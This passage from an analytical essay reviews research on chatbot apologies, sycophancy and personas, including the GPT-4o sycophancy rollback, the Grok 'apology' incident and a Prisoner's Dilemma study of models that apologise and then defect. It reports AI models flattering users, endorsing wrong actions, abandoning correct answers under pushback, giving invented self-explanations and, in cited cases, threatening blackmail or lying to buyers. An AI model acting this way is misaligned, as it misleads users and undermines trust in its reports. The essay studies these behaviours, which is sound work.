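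People who rejected an explanation said, in about 7 per cent of cases, that it made the chatbot less credible. Ashktorab and colleagues list this as a weakness, but it is useful for someone who has just received an invented reference. The warning that the chatbot does not check its output also applies to the replacement reference, so of the three styles, the explanation most helps people judge how far to trust the chatbot.

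That benefit depends on the explanation being true. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves, whereas a real chatbot generates its own. In an example from Magnus and colleagues, a user asked a chatbot based on Meta's Llama why it would not link to its sources. It said that links could violate copyright or look like endorsements, and apologised. When the user objected that this made no sense, it apologised again and said that its training data contained no web addresses and that it should not have mentioned copyright. The user had no way to tell whether the second explanation was any better than the first.

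The study measured which apologies participants preferred, not whether they relied on the chatbot. Participants never had to decide whether to believe the chatbot, and in every conversation the correction was right and Alice was satisfied. A company could learn from the study which apology users like, but not which one helps them catch errors.

#### Apologies and reliance

In *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, Turel and Cui (2026) ran two experiments in which people estimated weights or judged attractiveness with advice from either an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave accurate estimates at first and then made a large error. Afterwards it gave no apology, a simple one, one that blamed its own limitations, or one that blamed something external, such as the images others had fed into it. The researchers then measured reliance by how much weight people gave to its advice.

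According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, reliance fell by an average of 0.45 after the AI erred and apologised, and by 0.34 after the human expert did the same. On the usual scale for this measure, 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. The AI's simple apology did not significantly restore either reliance or people's stated confidence. An apology that gave a cause helped in the weight task, and blaming something external helped more than admitting a limitation.

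These results count against premise 4 for a plain "sorry", which did not raise reliance. People were also harder on the machine than on the person, so they did not apply the same rule of forgiveness to both. Apologies that give a cause are more worrying, because the most effective excuse moved the blame away from the system and people could not check it. OwnYourAI reports that the paper considers whether such an excuse might be acceptable even when it is false, for example to keep the user of a navigation aid calm.

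In other studies, accepting blame worked better. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people rated voice agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. The results may conflict because the agents differed in how human-like they were. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, Kim and Song (2021) had 193 people make investment choices with advice from an artificial agent. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, a human-like agent regained more trust when it blamed itself, while a machine-like agent regained more when it blamed its circumstances. Chatbots that write fluently in the first person are probably closer to the human-like agent. If so, "I should have been more careful" would win back the most trust, even if the chatbot is no more careful afterwards.

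Apologies can also backfire. In *When customers know it's AI*, customers of a food delivery service judged identical replies to complaints. In emotionally charged cases, they reacted negatively to human-like language from an AI, especially when they knew an AI had written it. Someone whose dinner arrived an hour late may accept "we're sorry" from software, but a very upset customer may find its sympathy insulting.

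### A chatbot that corrects itself

In the studies above, the apology usually followed a complaint or an obvious failure. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) examined what happens when a chatbot points out its own mistake. In the study, 120 people with an average age of 31 talked for about 15 minutes to a friendly chatbot called Drew. Drew asked about their day and their favourite dish, and said it liked Italian food. It then made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who cannot fall asleep should stay in bed.

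Participants rated how much they believed the claim, and after more small talk they received a correction. The correction came from Drew for a third of them, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry for another third, and from a web page for the rest. They then rated their belief again and filled in a questionnaire about Drew. All ratings used seven-point scales.

| Who made the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
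|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The three corrections reduced belief by similar amounts, with no statistically significant differences between them. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew about 0.8 points more trustworthy than the other groups did, and also more expert. Their comments help explain why. Some saw the correction as a sign of honesty. Others thought that Drew had made a mistake in good faith, or that it "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". In the group that heard from the expert, one participant reinterpreted Drew's friendliness as a cover for wanting to lie. So a warm manner may make matters worse for a chatbot when somebody else exposes its mistake.

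Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction preserved Drew's credibility, but they measured credibility only once, at the end. Without an earlier rating, or a group that received no correction, the experiment cannot show whether Drew kept the trust it had, gained some, or lost less than in the other groups. Only about 102 of the 120 people also seem to have entered the analysis. They report the test statistic as F(2, 99), and with three groups the second number should be the number of people minus three. If the missing people were unevenly spread across the groups, or dropped out because they disliked Drew, the comparison could be biased.

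The study also reports that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction. The correlation was 0.38 in that group, so self-disclosure accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in belief change, and it was close to zero in the other two groups. Each group had perhaps 35 people, so the finding needs to be replicated before a designer acts on it. By contrast, one participant reported "the same feelings towards Drew as I have toward my pencil eraser" and treated the correction as an unsupported claim.

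The experiment supports part of premise 4, because the content of the correction was similar for everyone while trust in Drew depended on who delivered it. It is harder to say whether the extra trust was a mistake. A chatbot that regularly notices and reports its own errors deserves more trust than one that does not, but participants saw only one correction, and it was scripted. Drew had not checked a source or learned anything, so the people who praised it for doing so were wrong, though they could reasonably have concluded the same about a person.

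Every correction in this study and in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues was true, unlike that of the example chatbot that apologises for "Sydney" and then offers "Melbourne". If people believe a friendly chatbot's true corrections because they like it, they may believe its false ones for the same reason. An experimenter could test this by having Drew replace a true statement with a false correction, and could tell participants the truth afterwards.

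### Whether an apology predicts what a model does next

Whether people should trust a model more after it apologizes depends on what the model does next. *From Apology to Action* provides the most detailed evidence. It tested four commercial models between August and October 2026 on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player receives 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives none and the other receives 10. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

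The researchers told the models how the previous round had ended instead of having them play it. Each model then decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. Both players saw these messages and chose their next move. In a second experiment, a model that apologised could also offer compensation by taking on some of the other player's penalty points. The two experiments comprised 8,640 games.

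The table's first column of figures shows whether a model apologized more often when it was at fault. It is the model's apology rate after only it had defected, minus its rate after only the other player had defected, in games where the models also received information about an earlier round. The other two columns cover apologies a model made after only it had defected.

| Model | Difference in apology rate, in percentage points | Cooperated after apologising | Both players cooperated after an apology with compensation |
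|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +95 | 96% | 29 of 29 games |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +97 | 99% | 8 of 8 games |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +14 | 73% | 3 of 14 games |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 | 48% | 1 of 30 games |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every defection and seldom otherwise, so their apologies were a good sign that they had defected. They nearly always cooperated afterwards. It is less clear whether the apologies helped predict this cooperation, because the two models hardly ever defected without apologising and might have cooperated just as often if they hadn't apologised.

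Claude's apologies helped predict its next move, but the direction depended on which player had defected. When only Claude had defected, it then cooperated in 73 per cent of the games in which it apologised and 41 per cent of those in which it did not. When only the other player had defected, Claude cooperated in 48 per cent of games after apologising and 68 per cent without an apology. Claude also sometimes apologised after both players had cooperated, but only in the version of the game with the harshest penalties for cooperating.

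After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated in 49 per cent of the games in which it apologised, compared with 94 per cent of those in which it did not. It also almost always apologised after the other player had exploited it. In the first experiment, when it had no information about earlier rounds, all 30 of these apologies were followed by a round in which both players defected. A person who learned what an apology means from GPT-5.5 would badly misinterpret Mistral's apologies.

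In the game, compensation did not reliably separate serious apologies from empty ones. After Claude alone had defected, it and its opponent both cooperated in 9 of the 16 games in which Claude apologised without paying, compared with 3 of the 14 in which it paid. Mistral paid every time it had defected. In the 30 games in which it alone had defected, it then cooperated in 18, and its opponent cooperated in one. Between people, an apology seems more sincere when the speaker gives something up to make it. *Two is better than one* (Okada, Kimoto and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to service robots by having a second robot apologise alongside the one that had made the mistake, and people preferred the double apology.

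The transferred points may have meant little because the game ended after the next move, and the points served only as information for that move. A person who pays compensation has less money afterwards, but a model that gives up three points loses nothing it will later need.

Broken promises in the game are not necessarily evidence of deceit either. Mistral sometimes proposed cooperation and then defected, but both Claude and Mistral also sometimes described the option that meant defection as the cooperative one, so they may have misread the rules. Either way, the other player could not rely on the message to predict the move.

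The study's main limitation for the risk argument is that no users took part. Each model played against a copy of itself, so the results do not show how a model treats a person after apologising. The models also chose when to apologise, so the apologies may not have caused any of the differences in later behaviour. The Prisoner's Dilemma differs from a user's complaint about a wrong date, because the chatbot gains nothing by giving another wrong date and the user wants accuracy, not cooperation. However, the link between apology and later behaviour differed greatly between models, so one rule for interpreting apologies is unlikely to work for all chatbots.

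### The Grok apology of January 2026

Readers can also mistake who is apologising. In January 2026, news organisations were covering the use of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and underage girls without consent. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) recounts that Reuters asked xAI for comment, received the company's stock reply, "legacy media lies", and also found a post from Grok's account on the social network X. The post, addressed to "Dear Community", expressed deep regret for an image of two young girls and called it "a failure in safeguards". It said "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues" and ended "Sincerely, Grok".

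A user had asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology", and the post was its response. Reuters included the post in a story as if it were a statement, and other outlets then reported it too. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, CNBC reported that Grok was fixing the lapses, and the Guardian reported that xAI said it was working on its systems. xAI had issued no such statement, and Reuters later amended its story and headline.

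By Smith's list, the text looks like a strong apology. It gives the date of the incident and the girls' estimated ages, describes the image as a violation of ethical standards and possibly the law, accepts fault, expresses regret and mentions steps to prevent a repetition, which is more than most corporate statements do. But Grok generated it at a user's request, and might well have generated a defiant refusal to apologise if asked for one. Ball argues that the post contains no information, since Grok could not investigate how the image had come about and had no access to what xAI was doing about it.

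Ball suggests that the journalists saw what they expected, a statement in the usual form from an account that looked official. That is a mistake about the source, and a dry announcement from the same account might have led to the same headlines, so the case does not show that remorseful wording lowered their guard. The apology still mattered, because readers were told that xAI was reviewing its safeguards when it had told Reuters nothing of the kind. Only xAI could have accepted responsibility or committed to a change, and for a while the chatbot's text made it look as though xAI had done both.

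### When an apology would be informative

A chatbot's apology would be informative if it came mostly after real errors. Suppose that users object to 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong. If the chatbot apologises every time, the chance that an answer was wrong is still 40 per cent after an apology. If it instead apologises for 36 of the 40 wrong answers and 6 of the 60 right ones, the chance of a real error is 86 per cent (36 in 42) after an apology and 7 per cent (4 in 58) without one. To apologise this selectively, a chatbot must be able to maintain a correct answer when a user objects.

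The strength of an apology could also show users how serious a mistake is. Magnus and colleagues suggest that expressions of remorse should match the gravity of the harm. A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry" for a misplaced comma has no stronger wording left for a wrong dose of medicine. If it wrote "Corrected" for the comma and apologized only for the dose, a user skimming the reply would know which mistake needed attention.

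But a chatbot that recognises an error may still give another wrong answer. The chatbot that replaces Sydney with Melbourne has apologised for a real mistake, so its apology would count as a success in the calculation above. Users also need to know whether answers that follow an apology are more reliable than the ones they replace. A developer could measure this by objecting to a large set of right and wrong answers, then recording when the chatbot apologises and how often its next answer is correct.

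Magnus and colleagues also propose that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors, or discourage users from relying on it where it performs badly. Wording alone cannot make such a signal credible, but the chatbot could list what it has changed and name the source it has now checked, which the user can verify. The developer would have to do the rest, for example by recording the error, telling other users who received the same wrong answer, and publishing whether the fault has become less common.

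## Agreement and flattery

An unnecessary apology does little harm if the chatbot keeps its correct answer. The harm comes when it also agrees with a user who is wrong. The term sycophancy covers at least four behaviours, and each needs a different test. Suppose a user is thinking of lending £20,000 to a cousin who wants to open a restaurant:

| Behaviour | Example of a reply | How to test for it |
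|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Your business plan is impressively thorough" | Submit a much worse plan and see whether the praise changes |
| Agreeing with an opinion | "You're right, restaurants are safer than shares" | State the opposite opinion in a new conversation |
| Endorsing an action | "Lending the money is a generous and sensible step" | Compare the reply with advice from people who have no stake in the matter |
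| Dropping a correct answer | "You're right, 8 per cent of £20,000 is £1,800" | Object to answers known to be correct |

Only the last reply is clearly wrong, since 8 per cent of £20,000 is £1,600. The business plan may be thorough, so a single compliment does not prove that the model is sycophantic. Praise is sycophantic if the model would have given it to almost any plan.

A reply can contradict the user and still be sycophantic. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". The model rejects the user's statement but validates the user, which the researchers call social sycophancy. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) note that a sycophantic reply can be perfectly accurate, unlike a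 hallucination, which is made up.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is evidence only if whoever agrees might have disagreed. Suppose a user thinks a loan is as likely to be a good idea as a bad one, and asks a friend who approves of 90 in 100 good plans and 30 in 100 bad ones. The friend's approval raises the chance that the loan is a good idea from 50 to 75 per cent (90 in 120). Approval from a chatbot that approves of 95 in 100 good plans and 90 in 100 bad ones raises it only to 51 per cent (95 in 185).

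A user may mistakenly give the chatbot's approval the same weight as the friend's. A user who counted three approving replies as separate opinions from people like the friend would be 96 per cent sure that the plan was good. But asking the same chatbot three times adds almost no information, because the same bias affects every reply. An objection from this chatbot would be more informative than its approval. It objects to 5 in 100 good plans and 10 in 100 bad ones, so a plan it criticises has a two in three chance of being bad.

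People have ways to discount flattery, even from friends. Du and colleagues note that human flattery usually happens within known roles, such as employee and manager, and often in front of others who may ridicule it. The listener can also consider what the flatterer wants. A chatbot has no such motive, and usually nobody else is present to ridicule its flattery. It also flatters on every subject, whereas a person's flattery depends on their knowledge and position.

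### How training rewards agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in five AI assistants and traced part of it to people's ratings. Developers train such systems on data in which people choose the better of two replies. In the data the researchers examined, people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. People also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models, which are trained to predict people's choices, sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher.

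Raters' slight preference for agreement can make a model much more likely to agree. A common training method rewards replies that raters are predicted to like and applies a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing reply 60 times in 100, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical model of this method, complete training multiplies the original odds of an agreeing reply by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. If β is 0.2, the odds rise about 7.6 times, so a model that agreed half the time before training agrees 88 per cent of the time afterwards. If β is 0.1, it agrees 98 per cent of the time. In practice, developers stop training well before this limit and reward many other qualities.

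On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The company said the update had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Sun and Wang, 2026, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*). It said the model had also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In a longer explanation that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the model. This is OpenAI's explanation of its own mistake, and outsiders could not check the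 training data. Still, it fits Sharma and colleagues' findings, and the successful trial suggests users do not reliably reject a sycophantic model when they try one.

### Experiments with flattering computers

People responded to flattery from computers long before anyone trained a model on ratings. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattery group knew the compliments had nothing to do with their work. Compared with the people who got generic feedback, they still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more. They responded much like the people who received sincere praise.

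With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a considerable difference between flattery and sincere praise. It is therefore stronger evidence that flattery works than that it is as effective as sincere praise. The experiment also measured people's feelings and opinions, not whether they took the computer's advice.

Two later experiments at Hiroshima University did test this. In one, 72 people played a quiz game with a computer that flattered them, criticised them or stayed neutral, and that sometimes suggested their answer might be wrong. In the other, 60 people played a guessing game. At the end, the computer asked the players to help it by updating its database. The computer's manner made no difference to how many of its suggestions or requests people accepted, although the researchers had expected people to return its kindness by accepting more. The flattering computer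 made people calmer, but they did not particularly like it. They liked the critical one less than the others.

For simple compliments, these results are evidence against premise 4, since flattery improved people's mood without raising their reliance. Eun-Ju Lee's 2010 finding that flattery made attentive users suspicious is further evidence against it. However, a language model can also give reasons for agreeing with the user.

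### How often models endorse what users do

Cheng and colleagues made the largest comparison between models and people. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly in top-voted Reddit comments and in a few cases in advice columns. They gave the same requests to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They then used GPT-4o to sort the replies by whether they explicitly endorsed the asker's action, explicitly rejected it, or did neither.

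According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as 49 per cent more likely, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. The Decoder labels the gaps correctly. In a table in the paper's preprint, which has the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people endorsed the action in 39 per cent of replies that took a side, and the models in 77 to 94 per cent, with an average of 87. The gap is about 48 points, but the models endorsed users' actions 2.2 times as often as people did, so the usual wording understates the result.

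These percentages leave out replies that took no explicit side, which made up between 57 and 86 per cent of each model's replies and 69 per cent of people's. The researchers excluded them because human checkers could not reliably distinguish implicit endorsement from neutrality. The table below includes every reply and uses averages calculated from the preprint's figures.

| | People | Average of the 11 models |
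|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsed the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly rejected the action | 19% | 3% |
| Took no explicit side | 69% | 72% |

By this count, models still endorse users' actions about twice as often as people do. The gap is even wider for objections, which models raise less often than people do.

Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was in the wrong. The top comment on every chosen post blamed the poster. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51 per cent of cases. One poster found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. A reader replied that the park expects visitors to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

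The paper compares this 51 per cent with 0 per cent for humans, but the zero comes from how the researchers selected the posts. The models also had to choose between two verdicts, so tossing a coin would have cleared about half of the posters. To tell partiality from poor judgement, one would also need to know how often the models blamed posters whom readers had cleared. A further check, in which the models could answer freely, offers some help. They endorsed the poster in 56 per cent of the replies that took a side.

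The third collection contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. Among replies that took a side, the endorsement rate averaged 47 per cent and ranged from 22 per cent for a Qwen model to 71 per cent for DeepSeek. GPT-5 took a side in only 8 per cent of its replies. This collection had no human comparison.

The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the results do not describe today's models. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew, and it already endorsed the user in 91 per cent of the advice replies that took a side. When OpenAI went back to an earlier version, it removed an extreme form of sycophancy but left much of the ordinary kind.

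### What endorsement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four disputes from the forum. In one dispute, a man announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas gathering three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either cleared or blamed them. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

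In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The model had hidden instructions to regard the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table gives the estimated effect of an approving reply compared with a disapproving one. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

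| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
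| Wish to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's judgement were smaller when the conflict was real, as one would expect, since people know and care more about their own quarrels. A single conversation still made people surer they had been right and less willing to apologise or change. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

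A warm tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Whether they thought the reply came from an AI or a person didn't detectably change these either, although they trusted the source less when they thought it was an AI. So a developer could make a chatbot sound more like a machine, or label it more clearly as an AI, without reducing how much its agreement influences people.

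The experiments had no neutral condition, a serious limitation that the researchers acknowledge. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The approving reply may have made people more convinced that they were right, the disapproving reply may have made them less convinced, or both. The disapproving chatbot was also a poor model of honest advice, because the researchers instructed it to find the user at fault whatever had happened. They had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some users were probably in the right. If those users trusted the chatbot less because it condemned them unfairly, their reaction was not evidence of a weakness for flattery.

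The results support part of premise 4. The same model wrote the replies in both versions of the live chat, but people thought it was more capable when it agreed with them. This need not be a social response, though. People who are confident that they are right have reason to think anyone who agrees with them is well informed, just as they would trust a thermometer more if its reading matched their own guess. Either way, they trust the source more without evidence that the extra trust is warranted.

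### Whether users notice

Sun and Wang tested compliments and agreement separately in an experiment with 224 Americans, who chatted with a version of GPT-4o about self-driving cars for about six minutes. The chatbot always began with a balanced overview, then either adopted the participant's opinion or continued to give both sides. In each case, it either used compliments, such as "That's an excellent point!", or kept a neutral tone. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

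| | Adopted the user's opinion | Kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| In a neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

In Sun and Wang's study, agreeing with users made the chatbot seem less authentic if it also complimented them, and more authentic if it did not. They report in the abstract that trust followed the same pattern, but the evidence is indirect. They found that people who thought the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, and estimated the effect on trust through that link. Since participants rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, the study cannot establish which influenced the other.

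The difference between the versions was also slight. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for being complimentary and friendly, and the neutral one 4.81. The combined effect of tone and agreement on authenticity only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.033), so another experiment would need to confirm it before a designer relied on it.

The participants' comments make the result more believable. In the group that received both compliments and agreement, which would have had about 56 people, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A participant in the group with neutral agreement noticed that the chatbot was agreeing, but denied that it was programmed to: "I think I was making good points". The chatbot had been instructed to align with the user's viewpoint. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*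 (2026), Sun says that people can often recognise excessive flattery, but a change of opinion in a neutral tone is much harder to detect.

In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, 7 per cent of people who talked to the approving chatbot spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent for the disapproving one. Both chatbots had instructions to take a fixed side. Few people mentioned objectivity, but those who mentioned it seem not to have distinguished a biased adviser from a fair one.

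Braden Hall and William Hart (2026) included an ordinary chatbot, which the experiments of Cheng and colleagues lacked. In Hall and Hart's study, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. Jason Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), reports that people enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer messages, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on enjoyment, appeal and depth of thought.

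People can feel they have learned something without having learned it, and they may write at length because they are defending themselves. The result for the default chatbot is more important because it suggests that the approving chatbot in such experiments is a fair stand-in for ordinary products. Cheng and colleagues also found this when they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from their live chats and measured how often the two models endorsed the user.

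Hall and Hart lean towards the view that people's wish for validation shapes chatbots as well as being shaped by them. But people may want different things at different times. Someone who enjoys validation after an argument with their partner might still choose a chatbot that challenges them if asked in advance which one to consult about the relationship. A company that measures enjoyment at the end of each chat records only the preference for validation.

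Validation may also affect political opinions. According to Tech Policy Press, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) assigned people to discuss subjects such as gun control and abortion with a validating, disagreeing or unprompted chatbot. They found that sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. PsyPost reports that these chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average.

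Together, the experiments suggest that users notice praise more easily than agreement. Users can recognise a compliment from its wording, but to recognise empty agreement they would have to know what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite view, which a single conversation never shows. The GPT-4o update was conspicuous because its praise was effusive. A model that agreed with users just as readily in a sober tone might have stayed in use much longer.

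### Reducing sycophancy

Sycophancy remains common in current models, though Pulipaka and colleagues reduced it sharply in tests by instructing models to put accuracy first. Jason Lee describes a simulation at Georgia Tech in which telling a model not to simply agree cut replies that went along with delusions by 73.8 per cent. This is a relative reduction, so the number of such replies left depends on how many there were at first.

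Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried turning the user's statement into a question before the model answered it (Fortune, 2026). "Restaurants are safer than shares" would become "Are restaurants safer than shares?", which leaves the model less of an opinion to agree with. The method is less useful for disputes, because a user's account of a quarrel is one-sided even when it ends in a question.

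Users can test whether a chatbot is just agreeing with them. Someone who has quarrelled with a flatmate could start a new conversation, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, and describe the quarrel as the flatmate would. If the chatbot now sides with the flatmate, its earlier support was little evidence that the user was right. Users can also present their own essay as a stranger's. But people who have just been told they are right have little motive to make this effort.

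Developers can also try to reduce sycophancy during training. Sun and Wang mention three methods from earlier research: fine-tuning on artificial examples designed to discourage sycophancy, adjusting the model's internal representations, and combining the judgements of several raters so that one person's bias counts for less. Combining judgements would help if raters had different biases. But if most raters like agreement, as the data of Sharma and colleagues suggest, their combined ratings will still be biased towards it.

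Any remedy for excessive agreement needs a test that counts two kinds of error: agreeing with users who are wrong and contradicting users who are right. Testing only for the first would reward developers for building a chatbot that objects to everything, which is no more informative than one that approves of everything.

Companies may have little commercial reason to run such tests, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were about 13 per cent more inclined to return to the approving chatbot. The researchers therefore suggest that regulators require an audit of a model's behaviour before release. The GPT-4o case supports this, because OpenAI's testers sensed a problem but had no measurement to weigh against the trial's favourable results.

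### Whether habits carry over to people

Reeves and Nass described people applying habits from human company to computers. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues propose that people also carry habits from chatbots into human company, which they call "norm leakage". People learn that a chatbot responds well to curt orders, never takes offence and rarely asks them to justify themselves. With enough practice, they may become curt with other people too, and get frustrated when a colleague objects. Sycophancy would make this worse by rewarding curtness with agreement.

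The clearest evidence that Gu and colleagues cite comes from experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 people. Everyone worked with the same GPT-4 model, but some thought it was an AI and others thought it was a person. Those who thought it was an AI wrote to it in a more demanding way and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The effect was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. In Harrell and Traeger's study of economic games, with 4,171 participants, people who had encountered uncooperative bots later cooperated less with other people.

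Neither study tested sycophancy. Tey and colleagues varied what people believed about their partner, not how compliant it was, and an uncooperative bot is close to the opposite of a sycophantic one. People may also have judged human work more harshly because it looked slow or clumsy beside the AI's, which would be an effect of comparison rather than habit. Cheng and colleagues did vary agreement, but they measured people's attitudes to the dispute they had just discussed, so their experiments show persuasion rather than a change in manners.

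Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence covers short periods and that nobody knows how long such effects last. They also mention that some users may practise patience with a chatbot, and that people may keep their manners for machines separate from their manners for people. To test the proposal, researchers could randomly assign people to use an agreeable or a firmer version of the same assistant for several months. Colleagues who don't know which version each person used could rate how that person handles disagreement before and after.

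## Persona and role-play

Users see a chatbot's warmth, apologies and agreement as traits of a single character, its persona. Knowing a person's character helps others interpret what that person says. For example, someone who knows that a colleague is cautious can treat her "I'm fairly sure" as close to certainty. According to Premise 3, such inferences are less reliable when they are based on a model's character. How much less reliable depends partly on who wrote the character and who knows that it is a role.

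### Three kinds of persona

| Persona | Who writes it | What the user knows |
|---|---|---|
| The default assistant, such as ChatGPT without special instructions | The developer, through training and hidden instructions | That it is an AI, but often not that somebody chose its manner |
| A named companion | The company that sells it, sometimes with details the user picks | That the name and life story are invented, but not which habits serve to keep them talking |
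| A role the user asks for | The user | That it is a role, though they may lose track of this |

Users easily overlook that the default assistant is a character, because it has the product's name and no life story. A companion is more obviously fictional, but its users cannot see its instructions, so they cannot tell whether "I missed you" is part of the personality they chose or is meant to bring them back. When a user requests a role, other people may not know it is a role. Readers of Grok's apology, for example, did not know that a user had told Grok to write it.

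### Dialogue as role-play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that everything a chatbot writes is role-play, including its default manner. They start from the base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained further in how to behave. To turn it into a chatbot, a developer puts a hidden passage before the conversation. The passage introduces a dialogue between a user and, say, a helpful assistant, and gives some sample exchanges. When the user asks a question, the model generates the most likely continuation, which is what the assistant in such a script would reply.

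The conversation then becomes part of the text the model is continuing, and can outweigh the opening prompt. If it drifts towards a love story or a tale about a rogue computer, the model can draw on many such characters in its training text. A user can steer a chatbot into one of these roles without meaning to. Shanahan and colleagues explain the early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot this way, after it reportedly professed love for a user and made threats of blackmail in February 2023.

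The model does not settle on a single character, so comparing it to an actor who has studied one part in advance is imperfect. In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A chatbot can answer consistently without having picked an object. If the guesser gives up, it names something that fits all its answers. If the guesser regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character works similarly, in that many characters fit the conversation so far and each reply rules some out. They add that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in notes hidden from the user.

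The account also distinguishes false statements by their origin, without assuming that the model believes anything. A model may make something up, and regenerating the reply then tends to produce a different answer each time. It may play an honest character with wrong information. A model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup would consistently name France as world champions. Or it may play a deceiver. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that sells overpriced cars and lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. One person could expose it by posing as both buyers.

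If a model gives the same answer when users ask again, it is therefore less likely to have made that answer up. The answer may still be wrong, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

### Whether a trained character is the model's own

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and conceded that it was unclear how further training affected their account. The products people use have had a great deal of further training, in which developers train the character into the model so that it appears without a script. It would be hard to call someone an actor if they had played the same part in every performance and behaved no differently offstage. On this view, "this model is patient" can be true in the way that "my uncle is patient" is true, as a description of regular behaviour that leaves open whether the model feels anything.

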